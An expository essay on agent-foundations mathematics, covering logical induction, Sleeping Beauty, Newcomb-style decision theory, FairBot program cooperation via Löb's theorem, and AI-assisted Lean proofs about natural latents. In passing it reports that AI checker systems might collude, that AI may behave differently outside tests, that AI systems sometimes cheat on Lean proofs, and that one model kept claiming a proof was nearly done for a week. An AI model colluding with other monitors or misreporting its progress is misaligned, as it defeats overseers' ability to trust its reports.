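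Continuity also avoids a paradox. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and everyone should buy it; otherwise χ is false and everyone should sell it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make a stable price impossible. When traders instead change their trades continuously with the price, a stable price exists, and over a series of such sentences it approaches 50 cents.

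### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the program to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved versions of ten more. Among their theorems are these:

- **Convergence.** The price of each sentence settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
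- **Coherence in the limit.** The final prices obey the axioms of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0.
- **Learning ahead of proof.** Take a sequence of theorems that is easy to write down, however long the proofs are. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the market comes to expect this of the nth run long before anyone could finish it.
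- **Statistical patterns.** If no efficient method can predict certain late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- **Self-trust.** Today's prices approach the prices that the market expects to set later.

The many properties that follow from the definition are good evidence for it, but some desirable properties are incompatible. An impossibility theorem shows that no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and have its credence in "every number has property F" approach 1 as it checks more and more numbers and always finds F. A logical inductor gives up the second property, and we have to decide whether that is the right sacrifice. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, calls logical induction a partial solution.

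Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked version of these proofs. One would confirm that the theorems follow, but it wouldn't make logical induction practical. The program simulates a growing collection of traders and finds its prices by brute force. It also can't focus its computation on a question that someone needs answered.

Even with a much faster version, we couldn't calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose we could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable in arithmetic, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price is still too low. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable. Otherwise, the price settles below $1, and the second search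 succeeds once the margin is small enough.

The theorems also don't restrict the prices in any finite period. If we replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense, the market is still a logical inductor. We therefore can't use the criterion to decide whether to trust a particular AI system's credences today. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their work with Solomonoff induction, which is also impractical but has influenced practical methods.

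### Sleeping Beauty

Sometimes people agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about what to believe. *Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty* quotes the standard version of one such problem, from Adam Elga in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, in which case a drug makes her forget the first awakening. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

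Kierland and Monton (2005) approach the problem by minimising expected squared error. Let x be Beauty's credence in heads, which is the same each time because she can't tell the awakenings apart. Her error is (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and x² if it landed tails. If we count every awakening, tails contributes its error twice, and the expected total is

½(1 − x)² + ½(x² + x²).

This is smallest when x = 1/3. If we score each run of the experiment once, by averaging the errors within it, the expected score is

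½(1 − x)² + ½x²,

which is smallest when x = 1/2. Both derivations are correct, and a proof assistant would accept either.

Some other scores give neither answer. *sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach* compares ways of combining errors across several experiments. If we average the error over all the awakenings in two experiments, the expected score is (5/12)(1 − x)² + (7/12)x², and the best credence is 5/12. As the number of experiments grows, the best credence under this score approaches 1/3.

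Betting doesn't settle the matter either, because the fair price depends on how often Beauty can bet. Suppose she can pay x dollars for a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she buys one at every awakening, she gains 1 − x dollars after heads and loses 2x dollars after tails, so the fair price is 1/3 of a dollar. If she can buy only one per run of the experiment, the fair price is 1/2 of a dollar.

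People who answer 1/3 can point out that, over many runs, about a third of awakenings follow heads. People who answer 1/2 can reply that Beauty knew beforehand that she would wake, so she has learned nothing about the fair coin. To use an accuracy argument, each side has to defend its way of counting errors, and neither accuracy theorem gives a reason to prefer one way over the other.

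## Cooperation between programs, and the counterfactual that decision theory still lacks

The two sides in the Sleeping Beauty debate accept the same calculations and disagree about what to believe. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, causes a similar disagreement about what to do. Ann faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she expected Ann to take only that box. The predictor has already left, so nothing Ann does now will change what is in the boxes.

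Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. If Ann learned that she was going to take only box B, she could be 99% confident that it was full. If she learned that she was going to take both, she could be 99% confident that it was empty. The expected values are:

- Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by its effects. Let p be Ann's credence that box B is full. Since her choice can't affect the contents, box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. People who reason this way usually leave with $1,000, while people who take only box B usually leave with $1,000,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality.

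Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write both theories as versions of one formula:

EU(a) = Σ_j P(a ↪ o_j) × U(o_j)

Here a ↪ o_j means that outcome o_j would come about if Ann did a. An evidential decision theorist replaces P(a ↪ o_j) with P(o_j | a), the credence in the outcome given the act. A causal decision theorist evaluates it in a model of the world by changing the act and everything it causes while holding the rest fixed. The expected utility theorem doesn't determine which of them is right, because it takes the probabilities as given.

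Evidential decision theory has a difficult case of its own. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking is harmless. Smoking would be evidence that Ann has the lesion, so the theory seems to imply that she should give up a harmless pleasure. Some of its defenders answer that Ann can already feel how much she wants to smoke, so smoking gives her no further evidence. But the same defence leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory on which she would take one box and also smoke. Part of the work in this area has become mathematics, because researchers replaced Newcomb's predictor with a program that reads another program.

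### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gets one more by defecting, whatever Ben does. The same is true of Ben, so both defect and get 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Now suppose they each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves.

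One solution, which several game theorists found independently, is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can take advantage of either. But if one player adds a comment to their copy, or writes it in another programming language, the two programs defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. In its simplest form this fails, because each program would simulate the other simulating it, without end.

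In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects if there isn't. PA is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can describe programs because we can encode any program as a number. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

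It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they play each other, because each searches for a proof that the other cooperates. It seems consistent for both to find proofs and cooperate, and also for both to find none and defect.

### Löb's theorem

Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in PA". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA proves "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. For example, it can't prove that Goldbach's conjecture is true if provable unless it can prove the conjecture itself. This is surprising because we trust PA and might expect it to prove the implication for every φ.

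To see why the theorem holds, suppose PA proves □φ → φ. We can construct a sentence ψ that refers to its own code, so that PA proves that ψ is equivalent to (□ψ → φ).

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then PA proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can check the proof of ψ. So it proves φ.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Together with our assumption, this means that PA proves □ψ → φ.
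4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. By checking this proof, it also proves □ψ.
5. From steps 3 and 4, PA proves φ.

Now let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. PA can prove both from the source code.
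2. It follows that (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

So two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, in an unpublished draft. The derivation doesn't assume that the two programs have the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

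FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot.

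FairBot passes the second test, but only because PrudentBot uses the stronger system for it. PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out. So PA+1 proves that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and therefore defects against it. PA can't prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove its own consistency. But PA can prove that PA+1 proves it. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and the argument continues as it did for two FairBots.

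Barasz and colleagues also show that a program of this general type needs something like the DefectBot test. One that considers only how its opponent treats it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. They think defecting against CooperateBot is obviously correct. It is correct given the payoffs in the table, but people who object to exploiting a harmless opponent may think the table leaves something out.

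### Proofs of limited length

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do if k were very large, and all of them were wrong at first. They usually reasoned that neither program would make the first move, so both searches would run out and both programs would defect.

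Critch's version of Löb's theorem applies to a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. Roughly, suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof within a length limit that grows fast enough with k. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. If p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", the two programs therefore cooperate once k is large enough. The result extends to any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, as long as their search limits allow for the length of the opponent's code.

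The theorem doesn't specify how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem for mathematicians. With an explicit bound that grows polynomially, a programmer would know how much searching is enough. Levine suggests starting with two particular programs and a weak proof system, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

### What the Lean versions prove

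At least three groups of results about such programs appeared in Lean in 2026. A. M. Berns's ModalAgents covers the programs of Barasz and colleagues, with no limit on the length of proofs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs with bounded proof searches. People first proved all 45 results about how pairs of these programs play, and an AI pipeline then reproved 40 by itself.

The largest such project is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026). It proves the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, counting each program against its copy, and these include the pairing of two bounded FairBots. People designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean. The proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's standard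 three.

About 96,000 of those lines prove that the proof system can check its own proofs without the checks becoming too long, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires. Critch and colleagues had assumed that checking a proof of length ℓ takes a proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ, and show that it is enough.

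Readers still have to check ten definitions and trust the logic library they rest on. The definitions cover the language and axioms of the proof system, the length of a proof, how sentences refer to programs, what a search looks for, and what a program plays. If one of them were wrong, the theorems Lean accepts would be about a different game.

Much can depend on these choices. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell posed the outcome of FairBot against CupodBot as an open problem.

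Duclaux and colleagues solve it with a short argument. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same exchange swaps FairBot and CupodBot, so the two must play opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The exchange works because Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system to be symmetric. The names of the two actions stand for 0 and 1, but the axioms don't specify which is which, and every symbol adds one to a proof's length. If a system wrote cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, exchanging them could turn a true statement into a false one, and this proof would fail. The 2022 problem didn't specify a proof system, and Duclaux and colleagues correctly claim a solution only for theirs.

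### Nine pairs and one problem about proof length

The other nine pairs all involve a program that has to prove that another program's search will fail. CupodTrollBot, for example, defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot it finds no such proof, because the claim is false, so it cooperates. FairBot will cooperate only if it can prove in at most k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates. To do this, it must prove that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing.

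Proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails may take more than k characters. From a contradiction, the system could prove that FairBot is CupodBot, so a proof that the search fails also shows, in effect, that the system contains no contradiction of about k characters or fewer. The system can prove this for any particular k, by checking every case if necessary, but nobody knows whether any such proof is as short as k characters.

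Duclaux and colleagues trace all nine undecided pairs to this question. In each pair, if the program found the proof it needs, the system would have a proof of about k characters that the system contains no contradiction of about that length. If someone showed that no such proof exists, we would know that all nine searches fail, and so we would know all nine outcomes. For now, a Lean theorem for each pair gives the outcome in either case. When they need a single table of results, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the searches fail, then repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption. A proof assistant is very helpful here because it forces them to mark what they haven't proved.

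Current AI systems don't hand each other readable source code or search for proofs about it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also consider programs that learn only something about each other. They worry about cooperation, because two AI systems that are supposed to check each other might collude. One of their theorems shows that if players can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees, then reading programs leaves the equilibrium outcomes the same as in the ordinary game. A similar problem arises when we test an AI system on a fixed set of inputs, because it may behave differently on other inputs.

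In simulations with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied a measure of how much each program learns about its opponent, from 0 to 1. In one setting, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the measure was 0.47, but every simulated population came to cooperate fully when it was 0.48. The threshold depends on how cautious the programs are and what kind of signal they get, so we shouldn't expect the same number in real systems.

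### Supposing that a function returned something else

In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In the formula above, they read a ↪ o_j as "o_j would come about if this function returned a". The counterfactual in causal decision theory changes only Ann's act and its effects, whereas the one in functional decision theory also changes everything else that depends on the same function.

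If two working calculators both compute 6288 + 1048, we don't imagine them showing different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem the same way, because the predictor has a model of Ann's reasoning. When Ann imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left box B empty, so she takes only box B. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and imagining a different choice doesn't change whether she has it.

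Functional decision theory's most distinctive recommendation comes in a case from Derek Parfit. Ann is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so under both causal and evidential decision theory she should not pay. If she knows in advance that she won't pay, she can't promise sincerely, and the driver almost certainly leaves her. An agent who follows functional decision theory would pay, so she can promise sincerely and usually survives.

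A causal decision theorist could also submit FairBot, so the FairBot theorem does not by itself favor functional decision theory, though some readers may take it as support. Ann chooses her program before Ben's program reads it, so her choice causes his program's response in the ordinary way. Barasz and colleagues say that provability provides a genuine framework for reasoning about counterfactuals, but FairBot follows a fixed rule and acts on a proof about what its opponent will actually do, without having to work out what would happen if it defected.

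Functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would happen if her decision function returned a different output. Suppose Ann's function returns "take only box B". It does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate the alternative, she has to suppose that the function returned "take both", which is impossible. Standard logic doesn't help, since anything follows from a contradiction.

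Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This is a reasonable start, but the mathematicians don't know which of the two is contradictory, whereas Ann needs an answer that still makes sense once she has worked out what her function returns. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues don't supply one, because a credence in one mathematical claim given another reflects whether the second is evidence for the first, not whether the first depends on the second.

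In their examples, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a graph with an arrow from the function's output to the prediction, and the right answer follows. A person has to decide where the arrows go. Pearl's methods can find some causal arrows from data, but no comparable method exists for the arrows this theory needs.

### The five-and-ten problem

One might hope to replace "what would happen if" with the "if" of ordinary logic. Researchers in agent foundations use a very simple choice to show why this fails. A program can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own source code, and it takes the $10 unless it finds a proof of this sentence, which we can call P:

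(it takes the $5 → it gets $5) ∧ (it takes the $10 → it gets $0)

If it finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. This looks like a sensible precaution. P seems to mean that the $10 note is worthless, which is false, so we would expect P to have no proof.

1. Suppose P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In predicate logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
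4. So P is true if it has a proof, and the proof system can verify this from the source code. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

The program takes the $5. The logic is valid, and Lean's kernel would accept every step. P is even true, because the program never takes the $10. The mistake was to use P to express that the $10 note is worth less, because P isn't a faithful formalization of that claim. Because of this mistake, the theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate also leads the program to a bad decision.

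Experts have overlooked the same problem. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and wrote that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean that DIMCID defects against every opponent if its search is long enough. If DIMCID finds the proof, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole sentence true. Since a proof of the sentence would make it true, the proof exists by Löb's theorem.

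We could use conditional probabilities instead of logical conditionals, but the probability of getting $10 given that the program takes the $10 is undefined if the program assigns probability zero to taking it. We could keep that probability above zero by having the program occasionally take each action at random. It would then learn what happens when it acts at random, which may differ from what happens when it chooses, especially if a predictor can tell the two apart.

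### Objections from Schwarz and MacAskill

The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have objected to functional decision theory on other grounds. In a 2018 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz discusses a case of blackmail. Ann can pay a blackmailer $1,000 or suffer $1,000,000 of damage, and the blackmailer makes the demand only if she predicts that Ann will pay. Functional decision theory may imply that Ann should refuse. Schwarz agrees that it can be useful to be known as someone who refuses. But if the demand has arrived anyway, Ann will lose either a thousand dollars or a million, and he thinks she should obviously pay.

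Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people who refuse don't get blackmailed. If the prediction is perfect, Schwarz's case never arises. Otherwise, the strength of the reply depends on how accurate the predictor is. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. Someone who always refuses still gets the demand 1% of the time and expects to lose $10,000. Someone who always pays gets it 99% of the time and expects to lose $990. So functional decision theory also implies that Ann should pay this blackmailer. With these amounts, it favors refusing only if the predictor errs less than about once in a thousand cases.

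Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to answer. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So under the theory, he should have a child. A man in his position who followed causal decision theory would be happier.

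Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their theory seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They could call this case unfair because it depends on the father, but on their theory the father's choice and the son's are outputs of one function, and they don't call Newcomb's problem unfair for depending on a prediction. They acknowledge having no exact definition of fairness. For example, someone could keep a copy of an agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. That seems unfair to the original agent, but it isn't clear how to construct an equivalent problem for an agent with a different theory.

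In a case from MacAskill's 2019 critique, Ann must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs her $100. The left box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that Ann would take the right box. If the predictor had expected Ann to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, Ann should take the left box.

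A defender can point out that people who would take the left box nearly always find it empty and save $100. Before the prediction, Ann would have to value her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars to prefer the other policy. MacAskill can answer that Ann is looking at a bomb, not choosing a policy before the prediction. Both sides have the numbers right but disagree about whether to evaluate the policy or the act, much as people disagree about whether to score Sleeping Beauty once per awakening or once per experiment. The problem is also fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, since the predictor responds only to what Ann does.

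MacAskill also objects that the theory draws a sharp line where there isn't one. Ann should take one box if the predictor models her reasoning, but both if it goes by where she grew up, which happens to correlate with how people choose. Prediction methods could fall anywhere between these, and at some point the advice must change. This objection seems less serious. Suppose that with probability q the prediction comes from an accurate model of Ann's reasoning, and that otherwise it has nothing to do with her reasoning. Leaving box A behind gains her q × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so the advice changes at q = 1/1,000. The value of each choice changes gradually, and any theory that maximises expected utility will switch when two options are equally good.

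But this calculation assumes that we can tell whether the predictor is computing Ann's function, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. It might compute a different function, or its makers might use the sign to mean "positive", and the physical machine would be the same either way. One can reply that Ann needs only a reliable translation from one machine's output to the other's. But if we allow any translation, we can also translate a lesion's effects into her decisions, and the theory would then imply that she shouldn't smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about the metaphysics of computation, but their theory needs some rule about which translations count.

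## Natural latents: AI-improved proofs about shared concepts

Translation is also a problem between minds. Ann and Ben might make exactly the same predictions about the world using different concepts, a possibility the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. There may then be no way to express Ann's concepts in terms of Ben's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Ann can be certain that a translation exists. Their question concerns AI as well as people, because someone who asks an AI to protect something needs the AI to have a matching concept of that thing.

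### Two thermometers

Suppose a room is at either 10° or 20°, and two thermometers in it are each off by up to 2°, independently of each other. In Ann's model the room's temperature is a latent variable, or latent for short. She uses it to explain the readings but doesn't observe it directly. It is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given the latent, the observations are independent. Once Ann knows that the room is at 20°, a reading of 21° on one thermometer tells her nothing about the other.
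- **Redundancy.** Each observation determines the latent by itself. If either thermometer reads 21°, the room is at 20°.

If Ann's latent were both the temperature and the first thermometer's error, mediation would still hold, but she couldn't determine the latent from the second thermometer's reading. A latent that never varies would satisfy redundancy trivially, but the readings would still be correlated given that latent.

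Now suppose Ben makes the same predictions about the readings, using some latent of his own that also makes them independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Ben's latent determines Ann's. When both conditions hold exactly, the argument is short:

1. Ann can work out her latent from the first reading or from the second, and she gets the same answer.
2. Given the value of Ben's latent, the readings are independent, so her two answers are independent as well.
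3. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary. So each value of Ben's latent goes with a single value of Ann's.

Conversely, among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones come with this guarantee. Ben could use either reading alone as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. If Ann's latent is a function of whatever latent Ben might use, it must be a function of each reading, which is the redundancy condition.

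Ben's latent may contain more than Ann's, so the translation may work in only one direction. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. The theorem also assumes that Ann and Ben divide the world into the same two observations and that Ben's latent explains all the correlation between those observations. For many pairs of observations, no natural latent exists.

### Approximate latents

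Real observations rarely determine anything exactly, so the theory needs a measure of error. H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the latent Λ after seeing X₁. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose the room is warm or cold with equal probability, and each thermometer reads only "warm" or "cold" and is wrong 1% of the time. After one reading, Ann has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the room is warm or cold.

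Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for such errors. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. Given the second batch, her uncertainty about the result of the first averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that anyone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

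There is also a weaker kind of redundancy. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explained it with a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goosebumps, depending on the temperature. Suppose both happen below 15°. Once Ann sees that the mirror has fogged up, she knows that the temperature is below 15° but not exactly what it is, and she learns nothing more about it from her skin. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like the temperature in this example stochastic. A deterministic natural latent is one that each observation (nearly) determines. To get one here, we can replace the exact temperature with whether it is below 15°.

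Writing I(A; B | C) for how much B tells us about A once we know C, the total errors are:

- Stochastic: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)
- Deterministic: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this kind of replacement is always possible. Lorell later proved the conjecture in this form: there is a constant C such that, for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some function of the observations has a total deterministic error at most C times the total stochastic error of any latent. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem*, which offered money for a proof in April 2025, suggested that this might be true because, if a latent is a string of bits and the later ones are mostly random, we can keep the first bit and lose very little.

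Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because researchers can look for three variables where each makes the other two independent. Deterministic latents are easier to reason about. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that they are approximately unique, so two people who each find one have found nearly the same thing. An earlier version of the translation theorem used stochastic latents, which put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything, according to the announcement of the new *Natural Latents*. The conjecture would let researchers search for stochastic latents and draw conclusions about deterministic ones. The 2025 translation theorem doesn't need the conjecture, because it uses the deterministic definition.

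### The proof that failed

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof and closed the bounty. In the mirror example, the proof first replaces the real temperature with one drawn at random from the temperatures that fit the state of the mirror. Once Ann knows the state of the mirror, she can't learn anything more about this new latent from her skin. The proof then improves the latent as far as possible and merges any values that lead to the same predictions about the mirror.

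The first step relied on an earlier lemma, which limited how much the random redraw could increase the other redundancy error. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the lemma. Its proof used an approximation that is accurate when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1, but the proof only showed that their difference was small. For example, probabilities of one in a million and two in a million differ by very little, but the second is twice the first.

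They also had a counterexample to the lemma, in which the error grew more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own calculations and had attributed them to numerical error. One of the people who found the counterexample had also suspected a numerical error and spent a full day looking for the bug. The lemma could not be repaired, because in other examples the error grew without limit. But the conjecture might still be true. One participant spent a week searching for counterexamples to it and always found a deterministic latent whose error was within a factor of two of the stochastic latent's error.

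### From 1771 to single digits

On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof in Lean with C = 1771, compared with a constant of 9 in the failed proof. He had spent about a month trying different ways of using AI models to formalize the problem and find a proof. He didn't write the Lean proof out in prose because he thought it unfit for human readers, and he hadn't gone through its internals carefully.

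Another researcher had tried to do the same with Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Fable claimed a similar result with a large constant, but it had found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times, and the researcher couldn't tell how much of it was valid. They asked for a Lean version and gave up after a week of being told it needed only a couple more sessions.

Other people then improved Lorell's result:

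| Result | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| C = 1771 | Lorell, with several AI models |
| C = 698 | Fable, run by a commenter |
| C = 517, then 96, then below 7 | later contributions, also with Lean proofs |
| A version for any number of observations | a commenter, who mainly credited GPT-5.6 |
| C must be at least 1.948 | a commenter, in a separate repository |

The last result corrected Lorell, whose numerical tests had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.838.

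### What people had to read

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that people need to run some tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code. AI systems sometimes look for ways to cheat, and Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let a checker accept a false theorem.

Another researcher could test Lorell's proof unusually well because he had written the conjecture in Lean without AI before Lorell's post. He connected the new proof to his own statement with a small amount of extra code, then ran everything through comparator, a tool that is harder to fool than Lean's ordinary check. He had to trust his own definitions and the checking software, but nothing written by an AI. A second reader reviewed Lorell's main statement and the definitions it uses, and thought they were correct.

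The later contributions show why someone has to do this reading. When Claude Opus 5 rechecked the 698 proof for a commenter, it confirmed that Lean accepted the code and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that the project's main theorem still had 1771, because 698 was in another theorem that nobody had yet connected to the main one.

The version for any number of observations had a more serious problem. With more than two observations, redundancy can mean that any one of them reveals the latent, or only that all but one together do. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls reveal a die's bias quite well, but a single roll doesn't. The commenter had read the formal statements and been happy with them, then realised that the proof covered the weaker kind of redundancy when he had meant the stronger. He later extended the proof to both kinds. Lean couldn't have caught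 the mismatch, because both theorems are true.

Claude Opus 5 also refuted a version of the conjecture that one commenter preferred, in which the deterministic latent must do at least as well on mediation as the stochastic one, with a redundancy error at most a constant factor larger. In the counterexample, X is a fair coin toss and Y is a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. It has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits and explains 1% of the correlation between X and Y. A deterministic latent that explains at least as much can't be constant. But X and Y have only four possible combinations of values, and every non-constant function of them has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times larger. If the stochastic latent reveals X one time in a thousand, the factor is a thousand. The commenter agreed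 and began working on a weaker version.

### How much the theorem says

The size of the constant matters in practice. For the warm-or-cold thermometers that are wrong 1% of the time, the state of the room has a total stochastic error of about 0.12 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 211 bits. This is useless, because a latent that never varies has an error of only 0.86 bits. With C = 7, the guarantee is 0.83 bits, barely better than the latent that never varies. Ann could use the first reading as her latent, with an error of 0.14 bits. For any C, the theorem establishes that the best deterministic error shrinks to zero as the stochastic error does.

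The Lean proof let strangers improve the result without anyone having to trust them or their AI models. But it gave the researchers little understanding, whereas the failed proof had seemed to explain why the conjecture was true. When someone asked why the problem had been so hard, Lorell had no idea, but hoped that a simpler proof would show why. Another participant expected to learn more from a bound close to the best possible, and promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof of one. One of the people who worked hardest on the extensions said that the conjecture wasn't particularly important to the wider research programme.

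### Are human concepts natural latents?

Neither theorem shows that people or AI systems use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell begin with evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Researchers have found representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar representations. This is good evidence for convergence, but minds could converge on concepts that aren't natural latents, perhaps because they learned from similar data.

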